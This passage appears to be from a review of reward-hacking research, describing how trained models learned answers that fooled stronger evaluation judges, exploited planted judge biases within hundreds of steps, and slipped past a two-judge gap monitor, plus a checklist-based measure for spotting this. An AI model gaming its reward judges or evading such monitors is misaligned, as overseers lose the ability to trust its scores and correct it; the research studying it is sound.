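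Judges can also share a weakness that appears only during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, describes models trained against judges that reason before they score. The models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. In another experiment it covers, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, so a short run can make a judge look safer than it is.

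This weakens a common way of looking for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one version, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another family both grade the model every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is taken as a sign of hacking, but the gap stays small if both judges wrongly reward the same exploit.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried a measure that needs no judge. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers would be without the checklist. The difference should shrink as the model learns what the checklist requires. In the runs with the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, although that judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. The measure closely followed the scores of the three stronger judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run.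 A team could therefore use it to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't measure qualities that the checklist leaves out. When the stronger judge supplied the reward, the measure kept improving to the end, yet *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.
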